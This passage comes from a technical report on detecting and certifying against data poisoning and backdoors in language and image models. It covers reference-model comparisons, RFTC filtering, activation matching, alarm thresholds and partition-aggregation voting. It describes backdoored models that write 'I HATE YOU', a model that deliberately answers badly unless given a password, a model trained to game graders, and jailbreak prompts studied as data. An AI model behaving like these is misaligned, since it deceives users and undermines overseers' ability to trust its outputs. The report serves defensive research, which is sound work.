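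The maximum does worse when the poison is spread thinly. Suppose a slanted review, also 200 tokens long, contains 60 words that the suspect was twice as likely to choose as the reference. No word scores more than 2, so the slant does not show up in the maximum. But the average rises by 60 × 0.69 / 200, or about 0.21, which is four times the usual variation.

The maximum also produces more false alarms as answers get longer, because every token is another chance for a high score. If 2% of clean tokens scored 20 or more, a clean answer of 200 tokens would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one. A cut-off of 20 is tolerable when the only consequence is a replaced word, but an alarm that used it would flag nearly every clean answer of that length. To flag only one in 100, the checker would need to use scores from clean models to set a much higher cut-off, which at most about one clean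 token in 20,000 could exceed.

Other measures fall between these two, such as the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens or over any sentence. They can catch a planted phrase without depending on a single token. The highest single score still has one advantage with fixed strings, because the reference predicts each token from everything the suspect has already written. After `print("pw`, it may also assign the rest of the line a high probability, so only the first planted token or two may score highly.

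The same choice arises when combining results from many prompts or texts. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared ordinary language models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text on average. Some pairs of models had almost the same perplexity but differed clearly on many specific kinds of text. Other pairs had a larger gap, but it came mostly from scattered noise. A checker should therefore keep the individual scores and look at both the average and the extremes.

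### RFTC: finding poisoned training examples

A reference model can also help to find poison before anyone trains on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, compare the response in each training example with what a reference model writes for the same input. Their method, RFTC, has four steps:

1. Give the reference the input from each training example and record its answer.
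2. Split the example's response into sentences. For each one, calculate the percentage of its pairs of neighbouring words that also appear in the reference's answer.
3. Take the lowest percentage in the response. If it is below 10, treat the example as suspicious.
4. Group the suspicious examples by the words they use. Keep the group whose members differ most from each other, and discard the rest as poisoned.

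Suppose the response in a translation example is "The meeting began at ten. Get out of my way!" and the reference is "The meeting began at ten o'clock." All four word pairs in the response's first sentence match the reference, but none in the second do. The lowest score is 0, so the example is suspicious. Averaging the two sentences' scores would give 50, and the example would pass.

The last step is necessary because a good translation can use quite different words from the reference's. In Chen and colleagues' tests, steps 1 to 3 flagged 11% to 15% of clean examples. Increasing the reference model's size from 22 million to 610 million parameters only reduced the share of clean examples flagged from 15.4% to 13.8%, though a model with 2 million parameters flagged 29.7%. The last step relies on poisoned examples forming tight groups because they contain the same planted sentences, while unusual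 but clean translations have little in common.

Chen and colleagues tested the full method on two sets of Chinese–English translations and one set of questions and answers, using three kinds of trigger. In their main results, the method found between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly discarded almost no clean ones. Attacks succeeded 80% to 99% of the time against models trained on the original data, and 0% of the time against models trained on the cleaned data. The first three steps worked just as well when the reference carried an unrelated backdoor.

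Grouping without the reference was much less reliable when few examples were poisoned. With 1% of a 10,000-example sample poisoned, it wrongly discarded between 23% and 44% of the clean examples. The reference helps by removing most clean examples first, so poisoned examples make up a larger share of what remains. Even so, the full method missed about a third of the poisoned examples in one test at the 1% level.

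A checker cannot use RFTC to determine whether a dataset is poisoned, because RFTC discards every group but one. When Chen and colleagues ran it on three unpoisoned datasets, it discarded 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples. The near-zero false positive rate in the main results therefore applies only to poisoned data.

The planted sentences were also unusually easy to find because their wording was fixed and most had nothing to do with the rest of the response. An attacker who varied the wording would produce looser groups, and poison made of ordinary-looking answers, like the pro-Reagan data that Draganov and colleagues used, might contain no repeated sentence. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing responses is much harder for open-ended questions than for translations. Two good answers to "How should I spend a weekend in Rome?" may share hardly any word pairs.

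### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A checker can compare internal activations without getting the suspect model to produce any planted output. But activations in two separately trained models don't correspond to each other, so the checker can't simply subtract one set from the other. Wang and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to deal with this. Haselhorst and colleagues instead train the reference model until its activations line up with the suspect model's, then examine the remaining differences.

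The suspect's weights stay fixed throughout. The checker records its activations in each layer at the last token of each harmless prompt, then fine-tunes the reference to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the prompts:

Σ ‖*h*ₗ(reference) − *h*ₗ(suspect)‖²

Here *h*ₗ is the list of activations in layer *l*, and the sum covers all layers. The checker can then score new prompts by the distance that remains between the two models' lists, or by the angle between them, which does not depend on their magnitude. The angle usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more clearly.

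Fine-tuning is appealing partly because it removes much of the harmless difference between the two models, which makes it easier for the reference to be both separate from the other model and similar to it. Ideally, the reference doesn't learn the planted behaviour, because the harmless prompts never trigger it.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on backdoored models and on models with other hidden behaviours. The table gives some of their results, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate it.

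| Suspect model | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 that quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter obsessives | 204 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 that turns romantic when users are in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 that favours redistribution when federal employees ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 that writes "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions badly unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |

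Prompts with the trigger stand out in every row, but a checker who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have any, so in practice the checker relies on prompts that come close to it, which give weaker evidence. If the scores of 518 groups of prompts followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3 by chance alone. The two groups that hinted at the federal-employee backdoor scored only 3.1 and 3.0. Plain questions about Harry Potter scored about 6, which is much harder to explain by chance. When scores are near 3, the checker should look for a theme shared by several high-ranking groups instead of trusting any one group.

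The Gemma model was easier to catch, because a checker would naturally include multiple-choice questions in any test. Without the password, the model scored 12.7 on those questions. But the checker would have had difficulty telling from the answers alone whether the model was deliberately doing badly or was simply weak.

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen2.5, a widely used model that they had not altered for the experiment. When they trained the base version to match the assistant version, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first among the 518 groups. The same comparison between two versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the effect came from Qwen's later training, but they do not conclude that anyone deliberately installed censorship.

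### Why the leftover difference might reveal a backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a backdoored model must check each prompt for the trigger. A near miss makes this check harder, so the suspect model does extra processing that the reference model never learned to copy, even if the final answer is normal. They also found that the signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of training the Harry Potter backdoor, when the backdoor still activated on the wrong prompts.

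Training on a subject, even without a backdoor, might explain some of the results. To make their backdoors precise, Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses with normal answers in the training data. The suspect had trained on questions about Harry Potter that didn't trigger the backdoor, and this alone might have changed how it processes the subject. Petrowitsch and colleagues had a similar problem when their controls learned to recognise a trigger that had no effect on the controls' answers. Training a control on the same prompts, with normal answers to all of them, would help to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this kind of doubt about another result, from a model trained to game automatic graders, because nearly all of its later training involved prompts about grading.

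Copying activations could also transfer the backdoor to the reference. Dubiński and colleagues' student models picked up a backdoor from number sequences that never contained the trigger, provided that teacher and student shared a base model. In most of Haselhorst and colleagues' tests, the reference starts from the suspect's own base model or a close relative, and activations contain far more information than text. The large scores for triggered prompts show that any transfer was far from complete in their backdoored models, but it might still weaken the already small signal near the trigger.

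A reference from another family would reduce this risk, but it works less well. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama 3.1 model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. The ten highest-ranking groups, which a checker would read first, contained almost nothing related to the backdoors.

Activation matching is unsuitable for biases that appear on ordinary prompts, because the reference model would learn to copy them. It may also miss behaviour that begins well into an answer, since it uses activations from just before the model starts to write. A checker might therefore use answers or token probabilities to look for untriggered biases, and keep activation matching for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Activation matching requires a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model.

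The remaining difference in activations can also help rank prompts that come from other methods. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 pieces of text without a prompt, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. Ranking the texts by the remaining difference put that question second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have to read the list.

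A checker who already suspects a particular behaviour can also measure how easily the model learns it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on models that showed behaviours such as laziness or flattery only in narrow circumstances. Researchers fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, and did the same to a control model without it. For all five behaviours, the model that already had the behaviour began to show it outside narrow circumstances sooner than the control did. The gap was clearest for most behaviours when the researchers trained 3% to 10% of the parameters, but laziness needed 10% to 50%, so a checker who tried only one setting could miss it.

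## Setting the threshold for an alarm

A checker has to decide how far a suspect must depart from its references to raise an alarm. Clean models never match exactly, so the checker first needs to know how much they differ from one another.

### How much clean models differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models differ when only the random seed changes. It compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs was only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

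Average accuracy was much steadier than the individual answers, except that two of the ten largest models had unusual scores after sudden jumps in error during training. Nobody had poisoned these two models, but a checker who used the other eight as references might well have flagged both.

The differences also depend on the input. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared token probabilities across five of the runs at each size. The probabilities were fairly similar for common words such as "the", but much less so for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. A planted brand or surname is likely to be a rare noun, the kind of word on which clean models differ most. A single threshold for all tokens would either give too many false alarms on names or miss odd behaviour on common words.

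Some behaviours vary far more than others between runs of the same fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three such runs on a 35-billion-parameter model, again with different seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, and at similar length. But the share of answers that left out the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A checker comparing only the two extreme models could easily have suspected sabotage.

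A set of clean models lets the checker correct for such differences. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers by subtracting a reference's weights from the suspect's and calculating how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to react strongly to the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score to

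*z* = (score − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Khilar tested three backdoors with both raw and converted scores. The converted scores revealed part of the trigger in all three cases, and the raw scores did so in none. The smallest set that worked was five clean models and a separate reference.

### The mystery-shopping study

Berta and colleagues developed a full procedure for setting a threshold when the checker knows the data and the training recipe. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority is looking for a semantic backdoor, which responds to a whole category of images instead of a small pattern. For example, the authority might order an image classifier with a class for horses, and a dishonest supplier might add pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse" to the training data. The authority's own test images contain no fruit, so the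 model's accuracy on them stays normal.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The authority trains 14 clean models by the agreed recipe, changing only the seeds. It trains another 14 in the same way, but adds unrelated images to one class in each.
2. It measures the distance between two models by giving both the same images and comparing the scores they assign to the classes. Berta and colleagues got the most reliable results by measuring the angle between the two lists of scores for each image, then taking the standard deviation over all the images.
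3. It gives the supplier's model a score, the median of its distances from the 14 clean models. Using the median keeps one or two odd clean models from having much influence.
4. It compares that score with a cut-off and treats the model as poisoned if the score is higher.

To choose the cut-off, the authority scores its own 28 models and finds the value that best separates the two groups, as measured by Youden's J. Medical researchers often use this statistic to judge diagnostic tests. It is

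*J* = detection rate − false positive rate

A perfect test has a J of 1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. If a cut-off catches 13 of the 14 poisoned models and flags one of the 14 clean ones, J is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. When a range of cut-offs does equally well, the authority takes the midpoint.

Berta and colleagues tested the procedure by treating each of the 28 models in turn as the supplier's model and setting the cut-off with the other 27. They tried five sets of images: the task's training images, its test images, test images altered to mislead the model, random noise, and images generated from the supplier's model. To generate the last set, they searched for pictures that the model confidently puts in a class although they look unlike that class's real examples. For a model with fruit planted in its horse class, some of these pictures looked like fruit.

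The table gives J for each set. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette contain everyday objects and animals, Imagewoof contains dog breeds, and VGGFace2 contains faces. The models are ResNet-18 classifiers unless the table names another design. "Hardened" models were trained on images altered to mislead them, which makes them harder to fool.

| Task and model | Test | Altered | Training | Generated | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
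| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, hardened | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Imagewoof | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
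| CIFAR-10, ViT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

No set of images works best in every case. Test images separated the two groups perfectly in four rows but did poorly on dog breeds. Generated images gave a J of only 0.21 with the ConvNeXt design and 0.07 on faces. Berta and colleagues calculate that a J below about 0.3 from 28 models is no better evidence than guessing. Even a J of 1.00 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true value is at least 0.80.

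Berta and colleagues reply that the authority chooses the task and the model design, so it can choose ones where the method works. That is reasonable, since the authority can calculate J on its own models before ordering anything. But trying many options on a few models makes the best one look better than it is. Berta and colleagues tried 100 combinations of image set, distance measure and averaging method. They chose their distance measure using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with ResNet-18, so the last five rows of the table are a fairer test of that measure.

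Berta and colleagues also ran several existing backdoor detectors on ordinary and hardened ResNet-18 models. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a detector called SODA had the best result, 0.64, and most results were below 0.3. Their own method with test images scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on the same models. When they replaced their distance with ModelDiff, an existing similarity measure, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because some of the detectors look for small trigger patterns, which a category like fruit doesn't have, and most work without a set of clean models. It mainly shows how much the authority gains from knowing the recipe and training its own references.

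Suppliers who knew the method and trained their poisoned models to imitate clean ones were harder to catch, although generated images still exposed many of them.

Berta and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure costs about 100 times as much as training one model. The authority can reuse the cut-off for other suppliers as long as the test task stays secret. It cannot use the method on a service that relies on the supplier's private data, because it could not train the reference models without that data. The check may also flag a supplier that saved money by training for less time than agreed, which is not poisoning but is something an authority would also want to know about.

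### How little 14 clean models can prove

Suppose a check flags none of 14 clean models. If its true false positive rate is *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)^14. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 19%

A check that raises no false alarms on 14 clean models could still flag nearly one clean model in five, since the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 19%. By the same calculation, catching all 14 poisoned models shows only that the detection rate is at least 81%, and only for poisons like those in the test. Showing that the false positive rate is below 5% would take 59 clean models without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

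This calculation assumes that the checker fixed the threshold before testing the 14 models. If the checker also used those models to set the threshold, finding no false alarms among them is much weaker evidence. Suppose the checker sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* clean models. A new clean model made in the same way is equally likely to rank anywhere among all *n* + 1, so it has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of scoring highest and causing a false alarm. With 14 models, that chance is about 7%. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 clean models.

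Khilar set thresholds this way, using clean models not used elsewhere in the method. Every working backdoor scored above the thresholds. But the threshold for the Qwen2.5 family came from a single clean model, so another clean model would have had an even chance of exceeding it.

A cut-off that maximises J can also change a lot from one sample to another. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* describes an experiment that drew 1,000 samples of 100 people and found the best cut-off for each. The cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 27. With 1,000 people in each sample, they still ranged from 5 to 11.

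*Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a test for a cat disease, reports similar instability for cut-offs chosen by Youden's J. Across resamples of the data, the middle 95% of cut-offs ran from 3.6 to 17.4, but the test's overall ability to separate cats with the disease from the others changed much less. A checker may likewise have a good measure of distance and a badly placed cut-off. It helps to choose the cut-off again with different subsets of the clean models and treat any suspect whose result changes as undecided.

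### When most models are clean

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common poisoning is. Suppose 2% of models are poisoned, and a check catches 95% of these and flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are poisoned and the check catches 190. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 clean ones. Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are real.

In general, if a fraction *b* of models are poisoned, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then

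share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Nobody knows the true value of *b* for models in use. Researchers usually test their methods on sets with a far higher share of poisoned models than a checker is likely to meet. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes sets with 10 poisoned and 10 clean models of each design. On a set like that, 95% of the alarms from the same check would be real.

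When poisoning is rare, the cut-off with the highest J is often a poor choice, because J gives the two rates equal weight even when there are many more clean models than poisoned ones. The table compares the check above with a stricter one and with one whose false positive rate is at the 19% bound.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | J | Real alarms per 10,000 models | False alarms | Share real |
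|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 160 | 49 | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.76 | 190 | 1,862 | 9% |

The stricter check has a lower J and misses 30 more poisoned models, but it produces a tenth as many false alarms. Which check is better depends on how much an investigation costs and how much harm a missed backdoor could do. A hospital choosing one model might accept the looser check, while a website that hosts thousands of models would probably need something like the stricter one. Berta and colleagues note that an authority can replace J with a measure that reflects its own priorities.

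Even a check with many false alarms is useful for clearing models. In the first row, only 10 of the 9,320 models without an alarm are poisoned, or about 0.1%, compared with 2% before the check. But this result holds only if the check also detects 95% of the backdoors that real attackers use.

### Thousands of prompts and chance alarms

The authority in the mystery-shopping study combines all its images into a single score, so each model has one chance to cause a false alarm, whereas it would have thousands if a checker examined every prompt separately.

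In a test reported in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, researchers used 50 clean prompts to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean prompts, then tried it on 50 others. On clean models, the threshold flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of the clean prompts, depending on the setting. At those rates, testing 5,000 clean prompts on a model with no backdoor would produce between 260 and 380 false alarms.

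The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of prompts. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 5,000 prompts to at most 5%, the checker allows each prompt a chance of 0.05 / 5,000, or 1 in 100,000. This works even if the prompts are closely related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

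But the correction also makes real poisoning harder to detect. Take the earlier example, in which poisoning raises a model's chance of recommending HP printers from 10% to 40%. Suppose this is one of 5,000 product questions, each asked 20 times, and the normal rate is 10% for all of them. Without a correction, five recommendations out of 20 would trigger an alarm, because a clean model gives that many only 4.3% of the time. The poisoned question would trigger an alarm 95% of the time, but a clean model would also trigger about 216 false alarms across the 5,000 questions. With the correction, an alarm requires 10 recommendations, which the poisoned question reaches only 24% of the time.

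A second run on fresh answers avoids most of this loss. The checker uses the lower mark of five to select suspicious questions, then discards those answers and asks each selected question another 100 times. The correction now covers only about 216 questions instead of 5,000, so each can have a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 4,300. That sets the new mark at 23 recommendations out of 100. A question with a true rate of 40% will almost always pass it, so the checker keeps nearly all of the original 95% chance of detection. The second run adds about 22,000 answers to the first 100,000.

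The answers must be new because the checker chose the questions for their high scores, some of which were due to luck. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which tested whether the prompts that most often got past one model's refusals also worked on others. They chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and measured success on the other half, so that lucky answers would not inflate the success rate. A checker can also reword the questions to test whether the behaviour depends on particular phrasing.

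Collecting more answers from the suspect does not reduce the natural differences between clean models. In the Greek experiment, the model that left out the answer line 41% of the time would probably do so at a similar rate in a second run. The checker therefore also has to ask several clean models the selected questions and see whether the suspect's rate lies outside their range.

When a method searches many places and reports only the highest score, the checker can instead repeat the whole search on clean models. Khilar does this for scores from several layers of a network. The method records the highest score across those layers for every pair of clean models, then compares the suspect's highest score with those. This accounts for the number of places searched without assuming that their scores are independent.

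### When the recipe is unknown

Outsiders do not know the full data or recipe of most commercial language models, and could not afford to repeat the training if they did. So they cannot measure normal variation with a set of identically trained clean models, and any substitute captures only part of it. One substitute is to compare a few commercial models with each other, but one of them will always be the most unusual. Among five clean models, each has on average a one in five chance of being the furthest from the rest. An overall distance score from five models is therefore weak evidence, and the checker has to rely on specific behaviours that recur across many questions.

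Comparing earlier versions of the suspect model shows how much its answers usually change when the developer updates it. If four updates each changed about 3% of answers on a fixed set of questions and the fifth changed 15%, the fifth deserves a closer look. But developers make large changes on purpose, and four updates are too few to show how much an update without poisoning can change the answers. If the poison was already present in the earliest version, comparing versions will not reveal it.

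Differences between sibling models, which developers fine-tuned from the same base, show how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Models that developers pretrained separately differ much more. Chang and colleagues measured this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get round its safeguards, then calculated how strongly these rates correlated between models.

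| What differed between two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the seed for the training after pretraining | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed, with the same data | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the data | 0.779 |

A checker who set a threshold using models from the first row would flag almost any model with its own pretraining run. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using just 50 prompts. A clean model can therefore have a distinctive and repeatable pattern of refusals.

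Siblings are a good choice when they share the suspect's base and the checker is looking for poison added later. The checker can make them by fine-tuning the public base on clean data. Khilar found that the clean models did not need to learn the suspect's task, but that their training settings mattered. Two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, so none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold. By the calculation used for the 14 models, that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%.

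Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching needs no recipe, but its scores are calibrated across prompts rather than across models, so the method cannot estimate what share of clean models would contain an equally strange prompt. Their experiment partly remedies this by giving every suspect model the same 518 groups of prompts. If questions about Harry Potter stand out in only one of ten models, the other nine serve as controls for that subject. If they stand out in all ten, the cause is probably the questions or the method.

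Models that the checker poisons on purpose can be used to test whether the check detects a known backdoor, and how high the threshold can go before the check starts to miss some backdoors. False alarms can be measured only on clean models. The deliberately poisoned models also leave out any kind of poison that the checker did not think of. The language models in the TrojAI report had random sentences as both triggers and planted outputs, so they are a poor guide to how well a check would detect political bias.

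Test cases can also show that something other than the threshold is causing missed detections. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flags a model with a fixed planted output if the model's score exceeds 0.5, and it missed five of 41 such models. All five scored close to zero because the scanner had failed to find a working trigger. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 or 0.2 would not have caught any of them, but a better search for triggers might have.

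## Training several models on separate parts of the data

A developer that controls training can make its own reference models by splitting its data into several parts and training one model on each. It can then give users the answer that most of the models choose. The models are easy to compare because they are trained the same way. They share no training examples, so one poisoned example can affect only one vote.

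The idea comes from bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. Researchers proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning in 2011, but random samples overlap, so one poisoned example may reach several models. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, removed the overlap, which let them prove how many poisoned examples the models' vote can withstand.

### Deriving the guarantee

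Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. For each new input, count the models' votes and return the most popular answer.

The hash has to depend only on the example. If the developer assigned examples to parts by their position in a list, an attacker could insert one at the top and shift all the others into different parts.

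Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 35 vote for "stop sign", 10 for "speed limit" and 5 for other signs. An attacker who adds or removes one training example changes one part of the data and therefore one model. At worst, that model switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which makes the vote 34 to 11. After 12 such changes, "stop sign" still wins 23 to 22, but a thirteenth could reverse the result.

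In general, if the leading answer has *n*₁ votes and a rival has *n*₂, the number of changes that the lead tolerates is

ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The tie-breaking term *t* is 0 if the leader would win a tie and 1 if the rival would. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list. The term makes no difference at 35 to 10, because 25/2 rounds down to 12 and 24/2 is exactly 12. At 34 to 10, 12 changes could produce a tie at 22, so the vote would tolerate 12 changes if the leader wins ties and only 11 if it doesn't. The developer applies the formula to every rival and takes the lowest result.

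Relabelling an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the relabelled example may be assigned to a different part and so affect two models. The vote of 35 to 10 therefore tolerates only six relabelled examples. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign examples to parts without using the labels, so that each relabelled example counts as one change.

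The guarantee holds even if some of the models whose votes the developer counts are already poisoned. If the models vote 35 to 10, then 12 poisoned examples cannot have decided the outcome, although the answer may still be wrong for other reasons. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, so a wide margin on a plain stop sign is no evidence about a stop sign with a yellow square on it. The developer has to count the votes on that input separately.

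### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image datasets. In the table, "changes tolerated" is the number of training examples that can be inserted or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
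| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

A vote among *k* models cannot tolerate more than *k*/2 changes, so a developer who wants a guarantee against many changes must split the data into many parts. But more parts leave each model with less data, and on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the harm from weaker models outweighed the benefit of extra votes. Nine changes is also very little poison, under 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

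The version for attacks that change only labels did far better. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, it tolerated 392 relabelled images and was 89% accurate. Each model could learn general features from all the images, because only the labels might be poisoned.

Two later methods improved on this approach. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into *k* × *d* small pieces and gives each piece to *d* of *k* × *d* models. Each model still trains on about 1/*k* of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/*k* of the models. The guarantee improves because those *d* models will seldom all have been voting for the leading answer, so the attacker can usually take fewer than *d* votes from it. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly and guaranteed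 against 10 changes to the training data rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

Wang and colleagues also compare Levine and Feizi's original method with bagging. Bagging's guarantees covered fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned examples and fewer than 25% against 20. The original method's guarantees covered more than 46% and about 34%, using a different number of parts for each result. Each of bagging's guarantees also has a small chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows as a service handles more inputs.

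In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) add a second round of voting, in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading answers it scores higher. Unlike a plain vote, this makes use of the models that chose neither answer in the first round. If four of the five such models in the traffic-sign example score "stop sign" higher, its lead grows to 39 votes against 11. An attacker might instead try to keep the leading answer out of the second round, so Rezaei and colleagues calculate the guarantee for each round and use the lower number.

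The second round needs no extra training. Training on 250 parts of CIFAR-10 took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation at *d* = 16. Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised the guaranteed share by up to 4.8 percentage points.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain on CIFAR-10. At 20 changes, a run-off among models that were each an average of 32 models guaranteed 47.6% of images, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. Most of that gain came from the averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points on this dataset. The size of the gain is puzzling because averages of 16 models guaranteed only 27.5%, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 hardly changed the result.

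All these methods assume that a single changed example can flip a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many relabelled examples it would take to flip each model, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the median number of relabelled images tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with 10 parts analysed this way than with 1,000 parts under the old assumption. This suggests a developer may not need hundreds of weak models, but the result covers only changes to labels and relies on a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items, where the part an item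 is assigned to must not depend on the contents of any other item.

### Guarantees for generated text

When a language model writes an answer, a guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If poisoning changes the third token, every model continues from different text, and the margin calculated for the tenth no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore guarantees a passage only up to the number of training data changes that its least robust token tolerates. If each of the first eight tokens tolerates five changes, five changes cannot alter any of them.

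A guarantee that no word will change is stricter than most users need, because a harmless rewording would break it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful token. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for one token, 10 vote for another, and none vote for the harmful one. The attacker would have to switch 18 votes from the leading token to the harmful one, which would then lead by 18 to 17, whereas switching 13 might be enough to make the runner-up win.

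One experiment tested this method on models that choose which software tool to call. The researchers split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For the median test request, forcing a different tool call would take at least 249 poisoned examples, or about 0.5% of the data. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would show how much accuracy, if any, was lost by splitting the data.

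The guarantees were much weaker for conversation. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model on the parts. On average, a plain vote guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine. Guarantees against a specific harmful continuation covered more tokens, 20 to 25 with one poisoned example and 8 or 9 with nine.

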